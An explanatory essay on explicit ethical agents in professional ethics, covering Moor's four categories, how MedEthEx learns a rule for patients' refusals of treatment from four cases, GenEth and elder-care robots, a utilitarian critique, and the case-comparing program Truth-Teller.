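# Explicit Ethical Agents as Aids to Professional Judgement

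## What is an explicit ethical agent, and what does it do for a practitioner?

An explicit ethical agent is a computer program that holds moral categories or rules, such as a duty to avoid harm, and applies them to the facts of a case. Some researchers want to build such rules into robots so that the robots behave acceptably among people. Others have built programs that advise doctors, social workers, engineers and other professionals on moral decisions. These programs date from the early 2000s. Nobody can hold a program to account for what it recommends, so it is not obvious why a professional should want its moral advice.

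Suppose a nurse recommends a treatment and the patient, a competent adult, refuses it. The nurse can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Accepting it respects the patient's right to decide. But the patient may have misunderstood what going without the treatment will mean, be giving in to a relative, or be too frightened to think the matter through, and in those cases accepting the refusal could cause avoidable harm. With MedEthEx, an experimental program for this dilemma, the nurse answers a series of questions about the case and receives an opinion on which course is ethically right, but still makes the decision. *Decision-making technologies* (Wallace, 2013), a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Macquarie University, treats MedEthEx as a good example of how a program can assist moral judgement without being a moral agent, that is, a being subject to moral requirements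 and properly answerable for what it does.

MedEthEx takes its moral content from principlism, an approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Clinicians who follow it weigh four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (doing no harm) and justice (sharing care and its burdens fairly). MedEthEx leaves out justice and treats the other three as prima facie duties, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty in the same case overrides it. For example, I ought to keep a promise to meet a friend unless that means driving past an injured cyclist.

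A program cannot observe whether an option respects a patient's autonomy, so its designers have to give it something it can calculate with, such as a number for how far the option respects or violates that autonomy. This kind of measurable stand-in for a moral consideration is a moral proxy. When the numbers for different duties favour different options, MedEthEx applies a rule it learned from cases that medical ethicists had already judged.

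### Moor's four categories

The term "explicit ethical agent" comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who classified machines by the role ethics plays in them. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, sets out four categories that first appeared in an article the year before.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Robot jockeys in Qatar also qualify, because they reduce the demand for enslaved boys to ride racing camels.

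The designers of an implicit ethical agent have built ethical considerations into it as fixed responses, usually for safety or security. An aircraft's warning system alerts the pilot when the ground is too close. A cash machine checks the balance, caps the day's withdrawals and pays out the right sum, all without any representation of honesty or theft. Unethical behaviour can also be built in, as in Moor's example of a home computer that a virus has set up to send spam.

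An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules of conduct that it adjusts or interprets to fit different situations, and it can resolve conflicts between them. Moor says such agents act from ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts according to ethics. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act, are a fictional example. Moor leaves open whether a real machine might get its ethics from a hand-written program, a trained neural network or simulated evolution. In 2007 Moor still called explicit ethical robots futuristic, although a prototype of MedEthEx, which was much narrower than anything in Asimov, already existed.

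Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations and can often justify them, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something) as well. Normal adult humans are the standard example. In Moor's view, researchers can work on explicit agents without settling whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent.

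Moor conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents "may in some cases be only a matter of degree". Two years later, he left this remark out of *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, which retold the scheme for general readers and is the version Wallace cites. The remark is worth keeping because some robots are hard to classify. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, written by a roboticist, describes a robot that simulates the consequences of each action open to it and then chooses between them using a set of safety and ethical rules. The article classes the robot as an explicit ethical agent, but also calls it an "ethical zombie" that cannot justify its choices afterwards. Moor's wording does not settle whether an explicit agent must be able to give its reasons or need only reason about consequences under ethical rules, as this robot does.

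In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) try to draw a firmer distinction than Moor's. They object that his depends on how the machine reasons internally, which an outside observer such as a regulator often cannot find out, and that he never defines "ethical". They use the word to mean a concrete set of expectations that people have of the machine. They count a machine as explicit in a given situation if it meets two conditions. First, the best available theory of its behaviour identifies some of its options as the ethical ones and predicts, at least in part, what it does. Second, nobody is in a position to guarantee that it will always choose one of those options.

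Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the maker can prove that the cleaner will never push the child down the stairs, the cleaner is an implicit ethical agent, and any such accident shows a defect in the product. If the cleaner instead works out the likely consequences of its movements and generally avoids dangerous ones, but the maker cannot rule out a push, the cleaner is an explicit ethical agent. A push may then count as a bad choice rather than a malfunction.

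Formally, let *A* be the options open to the machine at some moment, *G* the options that people's expectations permit, and *C* those that would be evidence of a malfunction. For an implicit agent, every forbidden option is a malfunction, so everything in *A* that lies outside *G* is in *C*. For an explicit agent, at least one option in *A* lies outside both *G* and *C*, so the machine could do something wrong while working properly. An explicit agent must also group its options in a way that respects the line between permitted and forbidden. No machine can meet both descriptions at the same moment, so the distinction is not the matter of degree that Moor described, at least for any single choice.

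The definition suits the problem of legal liability that prompted it, but it fits programs that give advice badly. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues hold that a machine that computes the best option from a table of numbers it is given is only an implicit agent, because its reasoning involves no autonomy. By that test MedEthEx would presumably be implicit too, since the same scores under the same rule always yield the same advice. Freedom to depart from a rule may be desirable in a driverless car, which might have to break a traffic law to avoid a crash, but a nurse has no use for unpredictable advice. Moor's looser test is better for a program that advises. A program passes it if it represents moral considerations and applies them to the case.

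### Machines that govern themselves and machines that advise

Much of the literature uses "explicit ethical agent" for a machine that reasons about its own conduct. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, argues that robots and other interactive systems will have to meet the norms of the people around them, from etiquette to law, or risk causing harm. Scheutz wants every cognitive system intended for human social settings to have moral competence, meaning the ability to judge situations by norms and values and to decide soundly. In 2017, Scheutz found that no existing cognitive architecture (the general design of such a system's reasoning) had even the rudiments of this ability. The agents discussed in *An AI Ethics Course Highlighting Explicit Ethical Agents* include a daycare robot, a bank guard, a lifeguard and a bartender. Each might meet a situation its designers never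 foresaw, and would then need principles to work out whether its next action was acceptable.

Wallace uses the term more narrowly, distinguishing ethical operation from ethical work. All artificial agents ought to operate within ethical limits; a hospital robot that lifts patients must not drop them. Only some do ethical work, which for Wallace means helping a practitioner to make an ethical judgement, and Wallace applies Moor's term "explicit ethical agents" only to these. Moor had allowed for such programs, since the 2007 article expressly counts a computer that serves as an ethical adviser as part of robot ethics.

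The two uses require different machines. Scheutz's robot acts in the world, often unsupervised, so it needs a good deal of autonomy and its moral errors do harm directly. An adviser needs hardly any autonomy. It may alert the practitioner to an issue, suggest a way of proceeding, or initially block an action, and its bad advice harms a patient only if somebody follows it. Wallace's hopes for such a program are correspondingly modest. It should identify the features of a case that call for moral thought, set out alternative courses when the considerations conflict, and reveal criteria that practitioners have been applying without stating them. MedEthEx covers one type of dilemma, while *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents an algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions.

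Functional morality, a term from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, differs from both uses. Wallach and Allen place machines on a spectrum from operational morality to responsible moral agency, with functional morality in between. A machine moves toward responsible moral agency as its autonomy and its sensitivity to values increase together. A machine with functional morality behaves as if it were a moral agent, though whether it is one remains an open question. The practical aim is to keep its conduct within ethical bounds.

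Scheutz's robots come close to functional morality, because a robot that judged its own actions well by moral principles would behave much as a moral agent does. But functional morality is a description of conduct, and a machine might achieve it through training, without containing any stated principles. Wallace's advisers, by contrast, contain moral categories but only use them to calculate and report, so they have no conduct that could resemble a moral agent's. Wallace says that they do not act "as if" they were moral agents and that they carry no moral responsibility.

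### The assessment tools behind Wallace's question

Wallace, who had earlier earned a master's in social work, came to ethical advisers through more ordinary tools, which the thesis calls decision-making technologies. These are structured tools, on paper or computer, that guide or produce a professional assessment. They take information about a client or patient, process it by fixed rules, and return a presumptive assessment and a recommended course of action. Such a tool may be as simple as a checklist. Child protection workers in much of the United States and Australia use Structured Decision Making, a set of checklists and decision trees for judging whether a child is at risk. Parole authorities use the Violent Risk Appraisal Guide, which rates an offender on twelve variables, including trouble at school and a record of non-violent offences. In medicine, electronic health records check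 a prescription against the patient's allergies and other drugs as the doctor types it.

Organisations brought these tools in to reduce avoidable errors, the kind a practitioner makes despite having the information and the means to do better. Wallace opens with a grim instance. Ebony, a seven-year-old in New South Wales, died of malnutrition in her parents' care. The child protection department had received 17 reports about her between 2005 and 2007, and none of its officers had seen her in the two years before her death. A system that flagged the missing visit might have helped. The companion case points the other way. David Iredale, aged 17, was lost in the bush west of Sydney and rang the emergency line repeatedly before he died of dehydration. Two of the operators, following the prompts of their call system, asked him at least 15 times for a street address or other details of his whereabouts.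 (The coroner thought that he might have died even if they had handled the calls properly.)

Studies have fairly consistently found that structured tools predict better than unaided judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with statistical ones, and in all but one the statistical method did as well or better. A 2000 review of 136 studies found clinicians ahead in only eight. The margins can be unimpressive. In one comparison of forecasts of violent reoffending, the tools were 53% accurate and practitioners 39%. A 2012 review of computerised decision support in medicine found that it improved prescribing and preventive care, with moderate evidence of less illness and no evidence of fewer deaths. Nearly all the research on Structured Decision Making came from the organisation that developed it. Wallace therefore claims only that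 such tools frequently outperform practitioners on comparable assessments when specific conditions are met. All of this work dates from 2013 or earlier.

Most of these tools have many values built into them, but a risk score is not an explicit ethical agent. One of Wallace's examples is the Apgar test for newborn babies. A midwife or doctor gives zero, one or two points for each of five signs (breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour), and a total below seven means that the baby needs medical attention. The value behind the test is the baby's wellbeing, and pink skin and a good cry are proxies for it. The people who designed the test decided in advance what matters and how much of it is enough. The calculation doesn't represent any duties, so it can't weigh one against another. In Moor's scheme the test is an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine.

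That does no harm in the delivery room, where hardly anyone would dispute what the score is for, but child protection is harder. Wallace describes a woman who has already harmed one of her children and is about to give birth again. She has since worked hard on managing her anger and on her parenting, and the authorities must decide whether to take the baby from her at once. A risk tool can estimate the likelihood that the baby will come to harm and compare it with a threshold. It doesn't account for the bond between mother and child, or for the damage done by removing a baby who would have been safe at home. An explicit ethical agent would treat the baby's safety and the family's claims as separate considerations, and would show the social worker how removal and support at home each fare on both.

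Even then, Wallace insists, the program has only matched data against parameters that its designers chose, and the social worker must still judge which way a borderline case should go. A risk score and an explicit ethical agent are alike in that respect but differ in what the calculation is about, and a tool can move from one to the other by small steps. Wallace imagines a nearly perfect risk-assessment tool, the Super Actuarial Risk Assessment Tool, which might recognise the mother's case as borderline and offer two scenarios, each applying its built-in values differently. Wallace introduces it as a risk tool and later credits it with identifying ethical issues, which roughly fits Moor's remark about degree.

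## How does a program turn moral duties into advice on a case?

When a nurse consults MedEthEx about a patient's refusal of treatment, the program scores both courses of action on each duty, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and tests the differences against a rule. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains how the program learned that rule from only four cases.

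The system has three parts. An ethicist uses the training module to describe a case, estimate how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and say which action is right. The module stores the case and adjusts the rule to fit all the cases stored so far. The nurse sees only a question-asking interface, which turns answers about the patient into scores. An advisor module then checks whether the rule makes one action preferable to the other and, if it does, recommends that action.

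A nurse can't be expected to know whether a harm rates one point or two, so the interface works out the score from the nurse's answers to its questions. For each duty, the designers drew up something like a flow chart, based on what ethicists had told them about this dilemma. Each answer leads to another question, a score, or a request for more information. For autonomy, the nurse has to establish whether the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands enough and is free enough to decide. Besides misunderstanding, family pressure and fear, Anderson and colleagues list lack of money, pain and the effects of medication as things that can make a refusal less autonomous.

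The team eventually wanted machines to follow ethical principles themselves, but started with an adviser for practical reasons. A human user can supply information that a machine cannot gather. An adviser can also be limited to a few situations, leaving people to settle the questions on which ethicists disagree. The team also expected the public to accept an adviser more easily, since people would still make the decisions.

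### Scoring the two options

Each score runs from −2, a serious violation of the duty, to +2, the fullest satisfaction of it. For the refusal dilemma, the scores have these meanings:

| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | Likely to improve quality of life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes; refusal fully autonomous |
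| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | Likely to improve it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes; refusal not fully autonomous |
| 0 | Likely neither to cause nor to prevent harm | Neither action likely to improve it | Not used |
| −1 | Likely to cause some avoidable harm | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Likely to cause severe avoidable harm | The other action would likely have improved it significantly | Not used |

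Autonomy never scores 0, because a refusal always involves it, and never −2, because nobody is proposing to force treatment on the patient.

The four training cases are short stories. In the first, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine. His decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it, even though the man will probably die. In another, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. He is misinformed, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept his decision.

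In the other two cases the doctor should try again. In one, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, fairly free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. In the other, a patient with a large benign growth on his face has resigned himself to life as an outcast and refuses simple, safe surgery. His doctor is convinced that depression is causing him to refuse.

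The table gives each action's scores in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Treatment refused | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Symptom relief | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
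| Facial surgery | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Adding up the scores would give the wrong answer in the antibiotic case, where trying again totals +3 and accepting totals −2, yet the verdict is to accept. Weighting the duties doesn't help either. Call the weights *n*, *b* and *a*, all positive. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, and doubling both sides gives 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Since 4*a* > 3*a*, this contradicts the antibiotic case. Anderson and colleagues therefore wanted a more flexible rule than a weighted sum.

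This is partly a result of the scale, which places a fully autonomous refusal only one point above a doubtful one. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +7 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for non-maleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would produce all four verdicts. A better reason to prefer a logical rule is that a nurse can read it.

### Learning the rule

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of the tables of numbers inside a neural network. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, introduce it with a toy problem about four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The learner starts with some background facts. Alice builds Lego for a living and enjoys it, Bob builds it but doesn't enjoy it, and Claire and Dave are estate agents, of whom only Claire enjoys Lego. It also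 has one positive example (Alice is happy) and three negative ones (the others are not). Its task is to find a rule that, together with the facts, implies the positive example and none of the negative ones. One such rule is

happy(X) ← lego_builder(X) ∧ enjoys_lego(X)

or, in words, anyone who builds Lego and enjoys it is happy. "Happy" here is a predicate, something that can be true or false of a person. Other predicates relate two things to each other.

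The number of possible rules is infinite, so the designers have to restrict the form a rule can take before the search begins. Some learners then work from the top down, starting with a rule that covers every example and narrowing it until it no longer covers the negative ones. Cropper and Dumančić note that the method can learn from very few examples, sometimes only one, whereas many other kinds of machine learning need large numbers of them. That suits ethics, where cases with agreed answers are scarce.

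MedEthEx learns the relation supersedes(A1, A2), which is true when action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. Each training case supplies a positive example and, with the two actions swapped, a negative one. The rule consists of clauses, and A1 is preferable if at least one clause is true. Each clause sets minimums for Δnon, Δben and Δaut, which are A1's scores for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy minus A2's. These differences can range from −4 to +4, so a clause with all three minimums at −4 is true of any pair of actions. The learner starts with this clause, which makes every action supersede every other, and then raises the minimums.

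Anderson and colleagues print only the finished rule, but readers can easily retrace the steps by taking the cases in order and raising each minimum only as far as needed to fit the examples.

The antibiotic case gives the positive example (−4, −4, 3) and the negative example (4, 4, −3). The negative example already has the highest possible values on the other two duties, so only autonomy can separate the two examples, and the rule becomes Δaut ≥ −2.

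The symptom-relief case adds (0, −2, 2), which fits the rule. Its reverse, (0, 2, −2), also fits but should not, so the program raises the minimum by one point, to Δaut ≥ −1. If it stopped learning here, it would accept every refusal, since accepting always does better on autonomy.

The chemotherapy case breaks that rule. The positive example (2, 2, −2) fails it and the negative example (−2, −2, 2) passes. No single clause can now cover all three positive examples without letting in a negative one, so the rule splits into three clauses:

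- Δaut ≥ 3, which covers the antibiotic case
- Δnon ≥ −1 and Δaut ≥ −1, which covers the symptom-relief case
- Δnon ≥ 1 and Δaut ≥ −2, which covers the chemotherapy case

The surgery case, (0, 4, −2), fits none of these and needs a clause of its own. Its reverse, (0, −4, 2), slips through the symptom-relief clause, which therefore gains a minimum for beneficence. The result is the rule that Anderson and colleagues published. A1 supersedes A2 if

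- Δaut ≥ 3, or
- Δnon ≥ −1 and Δben ≥ −3 and Δaut ≥ −1, or
- Δnon ≥ 1 and Δaut ≥ −2, or
- Δben ≥ 3 and Δaut ≥ −2.

Under this rule, the nurse should try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any avoidable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the nurse should accept the refusal. Anderson and colleagues point out that setting a lower threshold for harm than for lost benefit agrees with Ross, who thought it worse to harm people than to fail to help them.

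(A conference paper on MedEthEx from the same year lists five training cases, not four. It writes the comparisons with a predicate called "favors", which has a range, R, for the size of the gap between two scores.)

### All 18 cases

The dilemma has only 18 versions (3 × 3 × 2). The treatment may prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, it may bring no benefit, some benefit or significant benefit, and the refusal may or may not be fully autonomous.

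In one version that was not among the training cases, a patient who fully understands the situation and is under no pressure refuses a treatment that would prevent some harm and greatly improve her life. Accepting her refusal scores −1, −2, +2 and trying again scores +1, +2, −1, so the differences in favour of accepting are −2, −4 and +3. The autonomy difference of +3 satisfies the clause Δaut ≥ 3. With the actions swapped, the autonomy difference is −3, which is too low to satisfy any clause. The program therefore advises the nurse to accept the refusal.

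The same thing happens with every fully autonomous refusal, whatever is at stake, and that accounts for nine of the 18. For refusals that are not fully autonomous, the advice is as follows:

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| **Some harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

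MedEthEx advises accepting the refusal in 11 cases and trying again in the other seven. It never produces the contradictory result of ranking each action above the other.

Anderson and colleagues had shown the program four of these cases, and the rule gave the right answer in the other 14, but 12 of those answers follow from the training cases by common sense. If the nurse should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, then the nurse should accept one that will do less damage. If some harm and some benefit justify trying again, so do severe harm and a significant benefit. Only two cases needed more than this. In those, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm without otherwise improving the patient's life. A pill that lowers the risk of a stroke might be an example.

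An answer counted as "right" if it matched verdicts drawn from the project's own ethicist and from a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on making decisions for other people. The team took these verdicts to reflect a general consensus. The program therefore recovered a short, consistent rule from a set of expert judgements. That rule is useful if practitioners have been following it without ever stating it, but it gives no independent reason to think the judgements are correct. Anderson and colleagues also do not report a trial with nurses or patients.

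The advice also depends heavily on whether the nurse considers the patient's refusal fully autonomous. Changing that answer from "no" to "yes" reverses the recommendation in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit. MedEthEx leaves the nurse to judge whether a patient is too frightened to decide, which is often the hardest question at the bedside. Its questions may still help by making the nurse consider fear, pressure and misunderstanding separately.

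Outside the refusal dilemma, the rule can contradict itself. Suppose two options are equal except that one scores one point higher on preventing harm. The clause from the chemotherapy case ranks the safer option first, while the clause from the symptom-relief case lets the other option supersede it. This cannot happen with refusals, because the two actions' harm scores always differ by 0, 2 or 4. But Anderson and colleagues hoped to try the rule on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and the rule would need new training cases for many of those.

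### GenEth and the elder-care robots

MedEthEx began with three duties and a fixed scale. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes its successor, which starts with neither and builds up both in conversation with an ethicist. For each case, the ethicist names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, says how strongly each is present in each action, and gives a verdict. The program works out whether there is a duty to increase or reduce each feature, then learns a rule by raising minimums, much as MedEthEx did.

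The program also checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, either a verdict is wrong or the description is incomplete, in which case the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. In one of the paper's examples, a car must decide whether to take control from a speeding driver. Normally it should, but not if the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital. Speed alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the ethicist adds a feature for imminent harm to people.

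GenEth can also explain its advice by identifying the clause that determined it and the training case that clause came from. A nurse could then compare the patient with the one in the training case and perhaps decide that the two are not very similar.

To test the rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 questions from four fields: reminding patients to take medication, refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140 (88%), and on every question a majority agreed with it. The test was not especially demanding, because about 60% of the questions were training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112 (85%), and the one who agreed least did so on 21 of the 28 questions. The Andersons thought they could raise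 the figure by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might well work, but with a real patient someone would still have to identify those features first.

Of the four fields, refusal of treatment produced the most disagreement. The Andersons were not much troubled by this, because they had come to care mainly about robots and thought a robot unlikely to handle anything so sensitive. The disagreement is more of a problem for a program that advises clinicians, since the sensitive cases are the ones they would want advice on.

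The robots were for elder care. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, the Andersons give a rule that GenEth learned for a robot whose patient refuses a medicine. The robot must decide whether to notify a human overseer. It notifies if

- doing so is at least one point better at minimising harm, or
- doing so is at least three points better at producing benefit, or
- notifying is no more than one point worse on harm, three on benefit and one on autonomy.

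As in MedEthEx, preventing a small harm is enough to justify acting against the patient's wishes, but a benefit must be large. However, this robot's clauses for harm and benefit set no minimum for autonomy, so to prevent even a slight harm it would report a patient whose refusal was fully autonomous. MedEthEx would never advise pressing such a patient. Telling a nurse is perhaps a milder step than arguing with the patient, though the patient may disagree.

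The paper also describes an imagined day in the life of such a robot, called ETHEL. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking a pill that would make him more comfortable, and ETHEL accepts the delay. When he ignores a second reminder later, he will soon be in a good deal of pain, so ETHEL goes to find a nurse. The Andersons had put a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later described a simulated and a physical version.

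In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) found that GenEth shared a weakness with the other ethical reasoners they surveyed. These programs start reasoning only after something else has turned the situation into scores or logical statements, and in the published examples that step was either very simple or done in advance. This is a serious gap for a robot, which would have to work out for itself whether a resident is refusing a pill or has not heard, whereas an advisory program can ask the nurse.

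Researchers still use the refusal dilemma to test new methods, often with a care robot in place of the nurse. In 2025, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* used it as a case study in checking such models for errors. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, from the same year, represented it as a conflict between weighted arguments and allowed that justice may matter too, for instance when resources are short. Inductive logic programming is also used in law. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) use it to generalise rules from past verdicts under the Italian Criminal Code, in a tool meant to support legal experts during criminal trials.

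### Why start from prima facie duties?

Before the Andersons turned to Ross, they and Armen wrote a program called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham. It applied hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure for everyone affected. For each action, the user rated the pleasure or displeasure it would bring each person, from 2 down to −2, and the likelihood of that effect as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. An action that would very likely please one person somewhat, but had a slight chance of greatly displeasing another, scored (1 × 0.8) − (2 × 0.2), or 0.4.

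Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person could, given the same information. They gave it up because they thought the theory was wrong. It can justify violating one person's rights if enough other people benefit, even killing one person to save five. Ross's theory avoids this by recognising several duties, some concerned with consequences and some not. But Ross offered only intuition for settling conflicts between them, which leaves people free to favour whichever duty supports what they already wanted to do. The team meant to fill this gap by having the program learn a rule from agreed cases. They took the idea from John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which one moves back and forth between principles and judgements about particular cases, using each to correct the other.

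Utilitarians can object that this takes too much for granted. In *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) focus on the Andersons' claim that Ross's theory allows for "needed exceptions". They argue that a moral theory should decide whether the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified. A program trained on expert intuitions will reproduce them, including any that are mistaken. Lucas and Comstock believe that people and machines have a single overriding duty, which is to bring about a good enough level of expected welfare, though not necessarily the highest possible.

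Lucas and Comstock imagine a program called HedonMed built on this duty. It would start with much the same expert judgements as the Andersons' robot and at first give much the same answers. When it lacked time or information, it would fall back on rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties, an idea they take from the philosopher R. M. Hare. But it would treat those rules as temporary and keep calculating. As it gained more information about what makes patients' lives go well, its advice might move away from the experts' original judgements. Lucas and Comstock think it would respect autonomy in nearly every case, because people need a sense of control over their lives to be happy, but would on rare occasions override a patient's autonomy for the sake of welfare.

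Some of their criticism is mistaken. They describe the Andersons' robot as adding up its scores and choosing the larger total, but the antibiotic case rules out that method. They also say the robot stops calculating once it reaches a conclusion that contradicts a duty. The rule that MedEthEx learned doesn't work that way, since in all seven cases where it advises trying again, that advice goes against the duty to respect autonomy.

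Their main objection survives these errors. Agreement with ethicists can't show that the ethicists are right, and the Andersons' test measured nothing else. The Andersons' answer is to restrict machines to fields where ethicists agree, and to add new cases when a rule gives a bad result. That is a sensible policy for a tool, but it works only if somebody can recognise a bad result, which brings the experts' intuitions in again. HedonMed has a similar difficulty, because its designers must decide what counts as happiness and how much of it is enough. Lucas and Comstock accept that any program of this sort has to put numbers on moral values. They compare it to a doctor asking a patient to rate pain from one to ten, which feels odd but usually gets a usable answer. (Bruce McLaren avoided the problem in his program for engineering ethics by having it find relevant cases and principles without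 judging between the options.)

For clinicians, the man who refuses the antibiotic is the best test of the disagreement. MedEthEx advises the doctor to accept his decision, because he understands it and it concerns his own body. A utilitarian would point out that one more conversation takes little effort and might save his life. Advising against that conversation requires believing that a patient who has made up his mind is entitled to be left alone, even when pressing him would probably do more good than harm. MedEthEx learned this view from the ethicists behind it.

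## Can a tool help by finding precedents instead of giving a verdict?

MedEthEx and GenEth reduce each case to a few scores and return a verdict. Engineers with an ethical question can consult earlier cases instead. In the United States, the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions that set out the facts of a case, the questions it raises, the board's analysis and its conclusions. A program could search these opinions for those relevant to a new case and leave the judgement to the engineer.

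Engineers need the opinions because the society's code of ethics is so general. For instance, it requires them to hold public safety paramount, but an engineer who suspects a fault in a client's building still has to decide whether that means warning the client, resigning or going to the authorities. *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, by the computer scientists Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, draws a general hypothesis from hundreds of opinions on professional ethics. It argues that in some fields it is nearly impossible to define a principle intensionally, that is, by stating conditions from which anyone could deduce what it requires. Boards instead define their principles extensionally, through the growing list of cases to which they have applied them. On this view, an engineer learns what "paramount" demands by reading cases in which other engineers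 reported a danger or kept quiet about it.

Case-based reasoning is the branch of AI that works this way. A case-based program stores past problems, finds the ones most like a new problem, and uses them to help solve it. Ethicists have long called reasoning from case to case casuistry, and some medical ethicists revived the practice in the 1980s. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a procedure proposed by one of these medical ethicists, Carson Strong. One first identifies the principles and professional duties involved, the possible courses of action, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ. For each course of action, one then finds a paradigm, a real or imagined case in which that action would be justified. Finally, one asks which paradigm the present case most resembles. In the refusal dilemma, the man who turns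 down the antibiotic on religious grounds could be the paradigm for accepting a refusal, and the depressed man with the facial growth could be the paradigm for trying again.

### Truth-Teller

McLaren and Ashley built Truth-Teller at the University of Pittsburgh to make comparisons of this kind. The program takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a few paragraphs on how they are alike and how they differ. It works from a structured description of each dilemma, not the story itself. The description identifies the person deciding, the person who would hear the truth, and anyone else the decision affects. It also gives the relationships among these people (the program has about 80 types), the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. Every reason belongs to one of four families from Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding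 harm.

In one example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. Terry must decide whether to ignore it.

The program first aligns the two cases by pairing reasons that match. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These reasons look different but both belong to the fairness family, so the program pairs them. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty, and nothing in Victor's case corresponds to it.

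Next the program qualifies the reasons by attaching labels to them. A reason may involve high or average trust and duty, depending on the relationship. It may be altruistic or selfish, and may or may not have an ethical principle behind it. It also has a level of criticality, which reflects how serious the consequences could be. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if

- X is more critical than Y, or
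- X is stronger on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and weaker on none of them.

Victor's and Terry's fairness reasons are both altruistic, principled and of average criticality. A client depends on a lawyer more than one team depends on another team's coach, so Victor's reason has higher labels for trust and duty and is stronger. The test uses no numbers, and if one reason involved more trust and the other were more altruistic, with criticality equal, neither would be stronger.

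The program then chooses which points to present. It first assigns the pair to one of five categories, based on whether and why the dilemmas are comparable. Victor and Terry's dilemmas count as comparable because both have a reason of fairness for speaking and a reason of benefit for keeping quiet, so the program collects arguments in both directions. Finally, it turns these into prose, without recommending what either of them should do. One argument is that Victor may have the stronger basis for telling the truth, because his client trusts him. The other is that Terry may, because children are watching, the advantage to the team is probably small, and Terry's motives are wholly unselfish, whereas Victor may partly be hoping to win the client's goodwill.

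The output was quite different when McLaren and Ashley paired Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for the address of an intended victim. The program reported that the two dilemmas were hard to compare because a life was at stake in Josh's case.

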